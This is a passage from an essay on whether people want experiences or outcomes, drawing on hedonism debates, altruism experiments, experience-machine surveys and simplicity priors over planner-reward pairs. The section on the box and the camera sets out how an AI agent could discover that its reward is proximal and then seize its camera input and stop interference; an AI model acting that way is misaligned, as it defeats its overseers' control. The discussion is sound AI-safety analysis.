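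Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, replies that Stich's repair narrows the gap in reliability without closing it. A mutation could stop the fixed belief from developing, whereas the altruistic parent doesn't need that belief, and even small differences in fitness matter over many generations. The repair also doesn't help the argument from simplicity, because a fixed belief takes as many bits to describe as a revisable one. The evolutionary argument seems to favour altruism slightly, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has measured how often either design would fail.

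Garson also thinks that Bentham's motto conflates two claims. One is that people ultimately want pleasure. The other is that people ultimately want many different things, but a want persists only if satisfying it, or imagining its satisfaction, is pleasant. Garson rejects the first claim and defends the second, which he calls reinforcement hedonism. On this view, Ana may want the garden alive for its own sake, but she would gradually stop wanting it if it never gave her pleasure.

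To support this, Garson cites experiments by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat drank sugar water and hours later received a treatment that made it nauseous. Afterwards it still sought out sugar water. It lost interest only when it tasted the water again and immediately felt sick. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain adjust the value of goals and are not usually the goals themselves. Garson concedes that a traditional hedonist could also explain the rat's behavior. It is harder for a traditional hedonist to explain why some Parkinson's patients compulsively seek more of the drug L-DOPA even though they do not greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't.

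If Garson is right, pleasure can govern everything Ana wants without making her reward experience-based. The screen would then not give her what she wants now, however pleasant she found it.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The social psychologist Daniel Batson has spent four decades testing whether people who help others ultimately do so for their own benefit. He hypothesizes that empathy (feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need) produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. The rival hypothesis closest to the experience-based reading is that people help in order to end the discomfort they feel at seeing someone suffer. The two hypotheses predict different behavior when people have an easier way to end that discomfort, such as walking away. Leaving has the same effect for the observer as the screen has for Ana, since the problem remains but is out of sight.

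In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actress and the video was a recording. After two trials, Elaine said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each observer a questionnaire, supposedly filled out by Elaine, showing values and interests either very similar to the observer's own or very different. Each group had eleven students, and the following shares agreed to take the shocks.

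| Elaine's values | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Observers who felt little empathy mostly left when they could, as people trying to escape discomfort would. Those who felt more empathy helped whether or not leaving was easy.

Suppose that 18 per cent of the high-empathy observers would have helped when free to leave if discomfort were their only motive, the same rate as the low-empathy observers. Suppose also that 82 per cent would have helped if they cared about Elaine, the same rate as when leaving was hard. Ten of the eleven helped, which is about 850,000 times as likely if they cared about Elaine, or nearly 20 bits of evidence. This figure is rough because the rates come from the same small experiment, but later experiments by Batson's group with other needs and other ways of escaping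 gave the same pattern.

A hedonist can recover those 20 bits by assuming that the observers held one more belief. Perhaps people who feel empathy expect the thought of Elaine to keep troubling them after they leave, just as few people would expect to forget their mother's distress by leaving the room. If high-empathy observers believed this, they expected to feel better only by helping, and both hypotheses predict the same table.

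Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants thought psychological escape was easy. This is good evidence against this particular belief, at least in laboratory situations like Batson's.

Batson's side also needs extra assumptions. In a 1983 experiment, his group told observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even observers who felt considerable empathy then tended to leave when they could. Batson had expected this, because a stronger desire to avoid pain can override a desire to help. The explanation is reasonable, but it lets believers in altruism fit selfish behaviour into their theory, much as hedonists do with kindness.

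Other experiments tested selfish motives that have less to do with feelings. Fultz and colleagues (1986) asked whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer who hoped to find a friend, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. In one condition, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms to assure students that nobody would know if they declined. In the other, both the experimenter and Janet would know. Students who were asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time in both conditions, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

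An envelope would not remove the fear of divine punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that participants who expected such punishment for ignoring Janet would also have helped in both conditions, and that explanations of this kind have not yet been systematically tested. The closest evidence is a 1989 study, mentioned by Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) in *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in which the helping associated with one religious orientation was consistent with an altruistic motive but also with other explanations.

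In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different challenge, arguing that people help when they feel at one with someone. They measured this feeling by asking participants to choose among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to say how readily they would use the word "we". Batson's group found faults in the method, and when they corrected them, empathy again led to helping. It is also unclear whether picking overlapping circles shows that anyone confuses herself with another person. A larger online study of 680 people, by McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018, confirmed that empathy increases helping. This eases the worry about small samples, but hedonists never disputed that empathy leads to helping.

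People may also help out of habit. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that some helping continues because it benefited the person in the past, even when they expect nothing from it now. This explanation is psychologically realistic and resembles the indifferent pair, in which the planner produces the behavior regardless of the reward.

### Can a hedonist always find another explanation?

Sober and Wilson doubted that such experiments could settle the matter. According to Brunero's summary in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (2002), they thought someone could always invent a further psychological benefit that the helper was after. Batson objected in *Unto Others: A service... and a Disservice* (2000) that Sober and Wilson had offered only explanations that experiments had already ruled out, and that "no plausible egoistic explanation currently exists" for his results.

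A mechanical procedure can turn any outcome-based account into a hedonistic one. It replaces the person's reward with pleasure and adds to her planner a fixed belief that each action will bring exactly as much pleasure as the old reward would have assigned to its results. Both accounts then predict the same behavior in every experiment, including those nobody has run. The procedure takes only a few lines of code, so the hedonistic account is never much longer than the original.

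If Ana is convinced that a dead garden behind a perfect screen will feel worse than a living one, she is wrong about her own feelings, and her mistake makes her act as if she cared about plants. Her conviction restates a reward for living plants as a belief about how she will feel. Batson's experiments count against several versions of hedonism in which people have ordinary expectations about what will make them feel better, but they cannot test a version in which those expectations are copied from someone else's values.

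The recipe also weakens Sober and Wilson's own evolutionary argument against hedonism. If every altruistic parent has a hedonistic double who behaves identically, natural selection cannot favor one over the other for taking better care of their children. The argument works only against doubles whose extra mechanisms sometimes fail, so it becomes weaker the more freely Sober and Wilson let hedonists invent explanations.

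### The experience machine as a planner problem

Robert Nozick's experience machine seems to avoid these difficulties by offering people the experiences directly. Most readers say they would refuse to enter it, and many philosophers conclude that people want more than experiences. That conclusion depends on the planner, which is the assumed way people turn what they want into choices. Everitt and Hutter could be sure what their artificial agents would do because they had defined how those agents choose, which nobody has done for people.

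| Reward | Planner | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Sound | Refuses |
| Experience-based | Sound, trusts the machine | Enters |
| Experience-based | Prefers to keep what she has | Refuses |
| Experience-based | Distrusts the machine | Refuses |

Status quo bias, a preference for keeping what one has, appears in many everyday choices. If an account of Ana must include this bias anyway, using it here makes the account no more complex. The same goes for a general distrust of untested machines that attach to the brain. Sober and Wilson suggested that a hedonist could also explain the refusal another way: the thought of abandoning one's family for a delusion is painful now, and refusing ends the pain. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, reports that Sober and Wilson considered none of the traditional philosophical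 arguments against hedonism good.

Felipe De Brigard tested the status quo explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake, then asked whether they would stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent when they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison in real life, and 50 per cent when they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

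Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put a version of the original offer to students, and 84 per cent refused it. He then wrote a scenario meant to remove the status quo. A stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. 55 per cent of respondents said the stranger should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

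To see what status quo bias might explain, suppose that some people choose reality whether they start in it or in the machine, some choose the machine either way, and the rest keep whatever they have. Weijers's 84 per cent would then be the first group plus the third, and the 54 per cent who left De Brigard's machine, when they knew nothing of their real lives, would be the first group alone. That leaves 16 per cent who choose the machine either way and 30 per cent who keep what they have. These figures are only an illustration, because the two groups of students differed and so did the stories. But they suggest that status quo bias could explain a large share of the refusals, though less than half.

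Some of the remaining 54 per cent may have outcome-based rewards, but leaving the machine can also serve an experience-based reward. The students knew nothing about their real lives and might have hoped for something better, and a millionaire's life in Monaco could well feel better than their own. The prison story removes that motive, and only 13 per cent chose to leave in that version. This doesn't show that the other 87 per cent care only about experiences, because someone can value reality but not enough to go to prison for it.

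Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the device instead of the starting point. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), they found that 29 per cent of people would connect to a machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that produced pleasant experiences. Some of the resistance therefore seems to be to the machine itself, or to the way it cuts people off from the lives around them. A pill is less disruptive in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

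All these surveys record what people say they would do, and people who have never used an experience machine may predict their own choices badly. Still, the results make it unlikely that everyone wants only experiences and refuses the machine purely out of attachment to the status quo. That attachment would have led De Brigard's students to stay in the machine, but about half said they would leave.

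### A man who gives a little to charity

The same difficulty arises in ordinary judgements of character. Tom says that he wants the poor to be well off. He gives little, gives mostly when other people are watching, and picks charities that achieve almost nothing. Perhaps he means what he says but underestimates how much he can afford, forgets unless someone asks him in public, and is a poor judge of charities. Or perhaps he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares about the poor, which would explain all three habits.

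Suppose a basic planner takes 1,000 bits, the desire for the poor to be well off takes 200, and each excuse takes 60. The desire to seem caring takes 260 bits because its description has to include both the poor being well off and what people believe about Tom. The first two rows of the table show the totals if the excuses explain only his giving.

| Account of Tom | Reward | Planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
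| Cares, with three excuses | 200 | 1,180 | 1,380 |
| Wants to seem caring | 260 | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Cares, faults found elsewhere too | 200 | 1,180 | 1,380 |
| Wants to seem caring, faults found elsewhere too | 260 | 1,180 | 1,440 |

If we count only the length of the reward, the hypothesis that Tom cares about the poor is 60 bits shorter than the hypothesis that he wants to seem caring. If we count the planner and reward together, the second hypothesis is 120 bits shorter. A simplicity prior therefore favours the first hypothesis by 2^60 to 1 if we count only the reward, and the second by 2^120 to 1 if we count both, even though Tom's behaviour and the assumptions about length are the same.

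The last two rows show how Tom's behaviour beyond his donations could change the result again. Suppose he also misjudges his budget when he plans holidays, misses dental appointments unless someone reminds him, and buys useless insurance. Any account of him must then include those faults, so they no longer count against the charitable reading, which is now 60 bits shorter.

Preferring the simpler account of a person's motives may be how we often detect hypocrisy, and that is a fair reason to use simplicity in judging motives. Some people will think the shorter account in the first two rows has correctly exposed Tom as a hypocrite. But a person can be sincere and also have faults that show up only in his giving. A preference for simplicity would lead us to misjudge such a person, and the more particular his faults, the more confident we would be in the mistake.

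Tom's reward is experience-based if he wants the warm feeling of thinking himself generous, but not if he wants to seem caring, because his friends could think badly of him without his ever finding out. A system that acted on the experience-based reading could flatter him without helping the poor, whereas one that took him to want to help the poor would help him find a better charity and remind him to give.

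How simple hedonism looks also depends on what we count, but in the opposite direction. A reward that consists only of pleasure has a very short description, so hedonism looks much simpler if we count only the reward. Most of that advantage disappears if we also count the beliefs that link a person's pleasure to gardens, children and strangers in pain.

It is reasonable to count both the reward and the planner, because a reward predicts nothing until a planner acts on it. Counting the reward alone makes sense only if both accounts use the same planner, including the same beliefs. But adding up both parts is not enough, because the degenerate pairs do well on that count and give no information about what anyone wants. To compare the accounts fairly, we have to fix a plausible planner first and then work out which beliefs each reward needs. Ana must know a good deal about plants, water and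 her own eyesight whichever reward she has, and knowledge that both readings share doesn't affect the difference between them.

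## How many bits does each reading cost once the world model is counted?

Ana's world model is the largest piece of knowledge that the two readings of her could share. She needs it whether she wants a living garden or only wants to keep seeing green, because next month's leaves depend on today's watering.

Whether the world model adds to the length of a reward depends on the reward's input. A program given Ana's sensory input can detect green almost directly but needs a world model to infer whether the garden is alive. A program given a physical description of the world can instead look up the garden almost directly, but to infer what Ana sees, it must first locate her eyes in that description.

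The table gives invented lengths for both rewards under three conventions. Under the third, the reward can refer to any of 64 variables in a world model that the planner already contains, so specifying one takes 6 bits.

| What the reward program receives | "Ana sees green" | "The garden is alive" | Odds from a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sensory input | 40 bits | 1,006 bits | 2^966 to 1 for the experience |
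| Physical states | 100 bits | 30 bits | 2^70 to 1 for the outcome |
| The planner's world model | 6 bits | 6 bits | even |

The number 2^70 is about a billion trillion, and 2^966 has 291 digits. Ana, her garden and her behaviour are the same in every row, so these odds come entirely from the choice of input.

### Rewards that read sensory input

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains why an outcome-based reward needs a long description when it has to start from observations. The paper responds to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued that several kinds of artificial agent would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations much as the screen alters Ana's. One of these agents had a goal that its designers had defined as a function of its observations, so a false observation could satisfy it.

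In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its reward from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how well they are doing by that belief.

In symbols, let h be Ana's history of actions and observations, z a possible history of the hidden states, and q her world model. The reward for h is then an average over what might be true:

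u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z. Suppose Ana is away for a week and has left a sprinkler running. If her model gives the garden a 90 per cent chance of being alive, her reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, although she can see no garden at all. Now suppose she has ordered a screen and stopped watering. A month later she sees green, but her history includes the order, so her model gives the garden only a 5 per cent chance and her reward is 0.05. The experience-based reward would be 1.

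Hibbard calls this dependence on a model an "unavoidable complexity". In the table, the model accounts for 1,000 of the outcome-based reward's 1,006 bits, and the other 6 are used to pick out the variable for the garden. The experience-based reward takes 40 bits because it needs only a test for whether enough of the visual field is green.

A program of this kind can only estimate whether the garden is alive. If someone installed the screen while Ana slept, her history would contain no evidence of it, and the program would keep returning a high reward even if the garden were dead.

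The 1,000 bits may also be too many, because the program could contain a method for learning the model instead of the model itself. Hibbard's agents choose the model q with the highest value of P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q. In other words, they weigh how well a model fits against how long it is. This rule is short however complicated the world may be. (It could take an impossibly long time to run, but description length ignores running time.)

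A 6-bit label is no use, because nobody knows in advance which variable of the learned model will stand for the garden. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as a written description or photographs, to match against what it has learned. The specification might match nothing, leaving the agent with no usable reward. The problem is similar for a genome, which has to set up rewards before the organism has learned anything.

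If the learning rule takes 300 bits and the specification 200, the outcome-based reward falls from 1,006 bits to 500, which is still 460 bits longer than the experience-based reward. So as long as each reward has to work from sensory input alone, simplicity strongly favours the experience-based reading.

### Rewards that read physical states

Physicists usually describe the world from no particular point of view. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) represents such a theory as a program that outputs the entire history of the universe. To predict what an observer will see, he adds a second program that extracts that observer's observations from the history. He recommends choosing the theory and observer program with the smallest combined length.

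The observer program has to specify where the observer is. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. The program needs further bits to specify how she perceives, for instance which light reaches her eyes and what she can make out from it.

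An experience-based reward that reads physical states has to contain a program like this. In Ana's case, suppose it takes 60 bits to find her eyes and read off what reaches them. This is fewer than 111 because the states describe only her street. The test for green takes 40 bits, as before, so the total is 100.

The outcome-based reward takes only 30 bits because the states already list gardens and record whether they are alive. If the states listed atoms instead, the program would have to locate Ana's garden, which would take about as many bits as locating Ana. It would also have to define "alive" in terms of atoms, and that could take more bits than everything else in the table. The 70-bit advantage therefore depends on describing the world in a way that treats living plants, but not what people see, as basic. Sensory input has the opposite bias, because it treats colours as basic but not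 plants.

Hutter guesses that a computer program for all known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. The theory would then take between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, compared with 111 bits for finding a person, so counting it in the length of only one reading would settle the comparison before any facts about Ana were considered.

Astronomy shows why the combined length is a better guide. Tables from around 1600 recorded where the planets appeared from Earth. An Earth-centred model describes such tables almost directly, whereas a Sun-centred one needs an extra program to convert its positions into what people see. If both models fitted perfectly, Hutter would prefer the Sun-centred one only if it were simpler by more bits than the conversion program adds. Someone who compared the conversion programs alone would always choose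 the Earth-centred model. Someone who compares Ana's rewards by how directly they read her sensory input makes the same mistake.

### Sharing the planner's world model

Suppose Ana's planner takes 3,000 bits, of which 1,000 are her world model. If we write her reward as a separate program that reads sensory input, the experience-based account takes 3,000 + 40 = 3,040 bits and the outcome-based one takes 3,000 + 1,006 = 4,006, which is 966 more. But the outcome-based account contains the same world model twice, once in the planner and once in the reward. The shortest program for the planner and reward together would include the model once and let the reward refer to it. The outcome-based account would then take 3,006 bits, 34 fewer than the experience-based one.

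This advantage has a similar cause. Ana's model predicts what she will see, so it already has a variable for whether green is in view, and the 40-bit test for green duplicates it. If the experience-based reward also refers to the model, both accounts take 3,006 bits. (A code that gave some variables shorter names than others could break the tie, which is why it matters whether natural abstractions make outcomes cheap to name.)

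This argument assumes that the planner contains a world model at all. Some engineers have built capable agents without one, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks famously proposed that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model anyway. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and returns actions. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

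√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice reveals which goal is more achievable, and enough of these comparisons determine the probabilities.

Suppose a watered seedling has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the night. If an agent comes within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, an observer can estimate that chance from its policy to within about 7.5 percentage points. With goals of only two steps, the error could be 75 points, which would make the estimate useless. Richens and colleagues also show that nobody can recover a model from an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action.

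Like their agent, Ana's planner takes in a reward and returns a policy. If it would serve her well for many different rewards, it must contain the information in a world model, whichever reward she actually has. The indifferent planner need not contain this information, because it ignores its reward and so fails at most goals. The case for sharing a model therefore depends on first choosing a plausible planner, and that choice cannot be made on the basis of simplicity.

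The theorem shows that the information is present, but not that it is stored in labelled variables. It might be spread across thousands of habits. A reward could still recover it, because Richens and colleagues give a single algorithm that extracts the model from any agent meeting their conditions. If that algorithm took 150 bits, the outcome-based reward would take 156 and the direct test for green would take 40, so the gap would fall from 966 bits to 116.

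Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but Ana doesn't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, with an exception. If every state produces the same observation, the best policies may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover the probabilities from them.

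Similarly, a garden behind a perfect and permanent screen will always look alive, even if it is dead. A planner that optimizes only for Ana's experiences could treat the living and dead gardens as a single state, whereas one that optimizes for the garden itself has to distinguish them. The outcome-based account might need 20 more bits for such distinctions. The simplicity prior would then make the experience-based account about a million times more probable, even though the two accounts share nearly everything.

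But leaving those distinctions out may take more bits than keeping them. "Plants die without water" is a shorter rule than "plants die without water unless they are behind a permanent screen". At an ordinary window, Ana's model has to track water, roots and soil because they affect what she will see later. The simplest model that does this will probably apply to hidden plants too, since exempting them would take an extra line.

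The planner may not need much information about screens. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error allowed in the seedling example is about 0.0047, almost five times the probability. A planner could therefore be very competent and still be badly wrong about how often strangers replace windows with screens. If Ana's world model has no screens in it, it has no state in which her two rewards differ, and somebody has to extend the model before either reward can be applied to a situation with screens.

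Sharing the world model is the fairest of the three conventions, because it counts everything once and lets both rewards use it. But simplicity then gives little reason to prefer either reading, because the remaining differences are a few dozen bits in either direction, and changing the programming language can shift the comparison by far more.

### Converting one kind of pair into the other

The planner and the reward can also change together. Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives a bound on how much longer a compatible planner-reward pair becomes when its reward is defined over states instead of observations, or the reverse, although they did not compare experiences with outcomes themselves.

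Let K(x) be the description length of x, let O be the observation map, and let g be a program that infers the state of the world from what Ana has observed. Take any pair (p, R_e) that is compatible with her policy π and whose reward reads observations. A program can convert it in three steps:

1. Run p on R_e, which gives π because the pair is compatible.
2. Wrap π in the indifferent planner p_π.
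3. Feed the output of O into R_e, which gives a reward R_e∘O that reads states.

The new pair is compatible with π because p_π ignores its reward. The conversion uses the old pair, the observation map and a few fixed instructions of total length c, so

K(p_π, R_e∘O) ≤ K(p, R_e) + K(O) + c.

In the other direction, start with a compatible pair (p, R_s) whose reward reads states, and feed the output of g into R_s:

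K(p_π, R_s∘g) ≤ K(p, R_s) + K(g) + c.

Suppose the original pair takes 1,000,000 bits, O takes 60, g takes 1,000 and c is 200. Converting a reward that reads observations gives a pair of at most 1,000,260 bits, and converting one that reads states gives a pair of at most 1,001,200. If the original planner already contains O and g, the conversion can copy them, and each adds only the few bits needed to point to it.

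Most of the length of g is the world model itself. Given the model, a short program can infer states from observations, even though this looks much harder than the reverse. It can try every possible state and pick the one that best explains what Ana has observed. This would be slow, but it would add few bits.

The indifferent planner is needed because a converted reward can change what the original planner does. Suppose Ana would refuse a screen, and that g depends only on her current view and outputs a living garden whenever she sees green. A planner that refused the screen under R_s might accept it under R_s∘g, because the converted reward is just as high behind a screen. The pair would then no longer match her policy.

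A reward can also take the state as input without measuring whether the garden is alive. R_e∘O still gives 1 for a dead garden behind a screen, because it uses the state only to compute what Ana sees. To get an outcome-based reward, we can change the state so that Ana always faces a window, and then apply O. She then sees green if the garden is alive and brown if it is dead, so a reward for green equals R_out in all four states of the original table. This change adds only a few bits to the bound.

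The bound is less informative than it looks, because the indifferent planner makes every converted pair degenerate. The zero reward weakens the comparison further, because it depends on neither the garden nor what Ana sees and so belongs to both classes. Pairing it with the indifferent planner gives a pair whose length is within a constant of the shortest compatible pair of any kind. The shortest pairs in the two classes therefore have almost the same length, regardless of O and g.

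Banning the zero reward would not help much, since the indifferent planner works just as well with any other short reward. Keeping a plausible planner and giving up some generality is more useful. At ordinary windows, a planner that chooses by total reward behaves the same under either of Ana's rewards, so we can convert the reward without replacing the planner. If the planner contains a world model, the two planner-reward pairs differ in length by little more than the bits needed to point to a different variable. Both pairs are reasonable accounts of Ana and fit everything she has done so far, but neither conversion guarantees the same behavior once she encounters a screen.

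### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an artificial agent trying to work out where its reward comes from. Two of them describe their main example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

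The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. The "distal" model treats the number on the box as the reward, while the "proximal" model uses the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent. The two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit the past perfectly.

Unlike an observer of Ana, the agent can test which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the agent receives 0.9, so the distal model is false. The agent then has reason to control what is in front of the camera and to stop anyone from interfering, whatever happens to the world that the box's number describes.

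The experiment makes sense only if the agent takes both models seriously to begin with. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than another and cares only about its next five rewards. Such an agent should not bother to test them. A simplicity prior gives odds of about a billion to one when one hypothesis is only 30 bits shorter, so a fairly small difference in length could prevent the experiment. An agent that cares about rewards far into the future has more to gain from testing, so it would take a larger difference to stop it.

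Cohen thinks the distal model is far simpler for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" requires only the rules of the game. The proximal model must add that the program is on a planet where a computer simulates the game and issues a reward when it registers a win. If the rules took 2,000 bits and the planet and computer another 10,000, the distal model would start with odds of 2^10,000 to 1. The program would never consider interfering with the computer, and would find it hard to do so through chess moves. Chess resembles the convention in which Ana's reward is a function of physical states, since the program receives the board position directly and would have to add a description of its own sensors to express the proximal model.

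An agent that does useful work in the wider world has to understand computers, cameras and buildings anyway, so a hypothesis about its own camera takes few extra bits. Experience-based and outcome-based hypotheses can then both use the planner's world model instead of including their own, so the agent has little reason to dismiss either.

An interviewer asked Cohen whether designers could show the agent some examples with paper in front of the camera and tell it that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would need a way to tell it, such as a button. The distal model would stay the same, but the proximal model would get slightly longer, becoming "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button". He suggested that designers might be able to repeat such tricks until the proximal model was too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like others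 to investigate whether that is reasonable.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would work. First, if each exception added 15 bits, ten unrelated exceptions would add 150, but ten buttons that do the same thing would need only one clause, "as long as nobody has pressed any of the buttons". Second, the agent could place the source of its reward further inwards in its model. Cohen mentions a hypothesis in which the reward is the number that travels down a wire after software has read the camera's image. If the buttons act before that point, the signal in the wire already reflects them, and this version of the proximal model needs no exceptions.

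### From an agent's reward to Ana's

Much of this also applies to a system that tries to infer what Ana wants. Both readings fit her past behaviour, and their relative length depends on what the system has to model anyway. A system that works in people's homes has to model windows, screens and eyesight, so it can't reject the experience-based reading as needlessly complicated, the way a chess program can reject hypotheses that involve computers.

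The experiment with the paper doesn't carry over to Ana's case. When the agent covers the box, it receives a reward and can compare it with both numbers. If a system secretly installs a screen and lets Ana's garden die, it doesn't observe her reward. It sees only that she seems content, which both readings predict because she doesn't know what has happened. If she finds out and is furious, that supports the outcome-based reading only under some assumption about how her wants lead to her anger.

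The two cases also differ because the agent's designers built it to treat the number from the camera as its reward, which makes the proximal model true of the agent by design. No such design decision settles whether Ana's reward is attached to her garden or to her eyes, so the agent's discovery that its own reward is proximal is no evidence that hers is.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes a further ambiguity, faced by a machine that tries to infer people's purposes from recordings of their actions. On the distal model, people acted to bring about the ordinary consequences of their actions. On the proximal model, they acted so that the machine would receive recordings of human-like actions. A machine that acted on the proximal model would try to take control of its own input so that it kept receiving such recordings. Cohen adds that the proximal model may be easier to dismiss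 here than when an agent is learning about its own reward.

A likely reason is that Ana could water her garden for the sake of the recordings only if she knew about them. Any account that gives her this motive has to add a belief about the machine to her planner and explain why she waters on days when she thinks nobody is recording. These additions make the account longer without helping to predict anything else she does. But they count only against the idea that Ana acts for the machine's benefit. The experience-based reading needs no such belief, because she has always known what she sees from her window.

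## Does the small size of the genome favour rewards over sensation?

Ana's two possible rewards take about the same number of bits to specify once both can refer to a world model that she already has. But her genome was complete before she had learned any model, so it could not refer to "my garden" or "my friend's welfare". It could use signals from her eyes, skin and stomach, because the nerves that carry them grow to roughly the same places in everyone. So perhaps evolution had to build human reward from sensations and bodily states, and people ultimately want only those.

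### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries about 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the genome at roughly 10^9 bits and estimate that a list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10^15. The genome is therefore too small to hold such a list and can only contain rules for growing the connections.

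Much of the genome may also do nothing. A commenter on the essay *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* cites two estimates of the share that has a function: 80.4 per cent if any biochemical activity counts, and about 8.2 per cent if only sequences conserved across mammals count. The lower figure still leaves 500 million bits. The longest reward invented for Ana took 1,006 bits, about one part in 500,000 of that. The comparison is crude because DNA is not a programming language, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) disputes that it is a blueprint or an algorithm. Even so, the genome is too small to list everything an adult wants, but its size does not exclude a rule about one outcome.

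A short code can also produce an accurate detector. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a second network, with about 2,000 numbers, to generate those strengths. The generated network got 94 per cent of digits right before any training of its own, against 98 per cent for an ordinary network after full training. However, each pixel always arrived at the same input, so the biological equivalent would be an innate face detector connected to the retina. For a detector of thoughts about gardens, the genome would need a way to locate those thoughts in the brain.

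### Finding a concept that nobody has learned yet

Alex Turner (2022), an AI safety researcher, describes this obstacle in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't tell before training which parts of the network will encode it. So the engineer can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same problem applies to the genome if the cortex starts with random connections, as Turner thinks it probably does. He infers that no gene can hard-wire a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family or cheating.

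Turner argues that the genome couldn't rely on brains learning concepts in such a regular order that "person" always ends up in the same place relative to the visual areas, because the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way for the genome to access such concepts at less than 4 per cent. He later changed this to 8 per cent, then 3, and in October 2024 to 30, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that confines some of what an artificial network learns to chosen regions.

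Readers of the essay suggested that a genome could reach a concept without specifying its location. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby. This is nearly always a parent, and the chick soon learns to recognise that parent in detail. If a human or a glider is there instead, the chick follows that. Turner's side answers that imprinting relies on things the chick can sense directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can locate abstract concepts. That is right, but the chick still becomes attached to a particular animal, even though its innate detector responds to any large moving thing.

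Another reader pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict the signals from these circuits, so the thought of an armed stranger is linked to fear from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but doubted that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas.

*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* questions how bits are counted in the argument. Let x be a concept and E the environment in which a child grows up. The genome needs to supply only K(x | E) bits, the length of the shortest program that outputs x given E, rather than the K(x) bits of a full description. A full description of a bear might take a million bits. But if parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, a rule such as "learn what your parents show you" supplies that concept and many others in perhaps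 a few hundred bits.

### How an innate circuit could respond to a friend's pain

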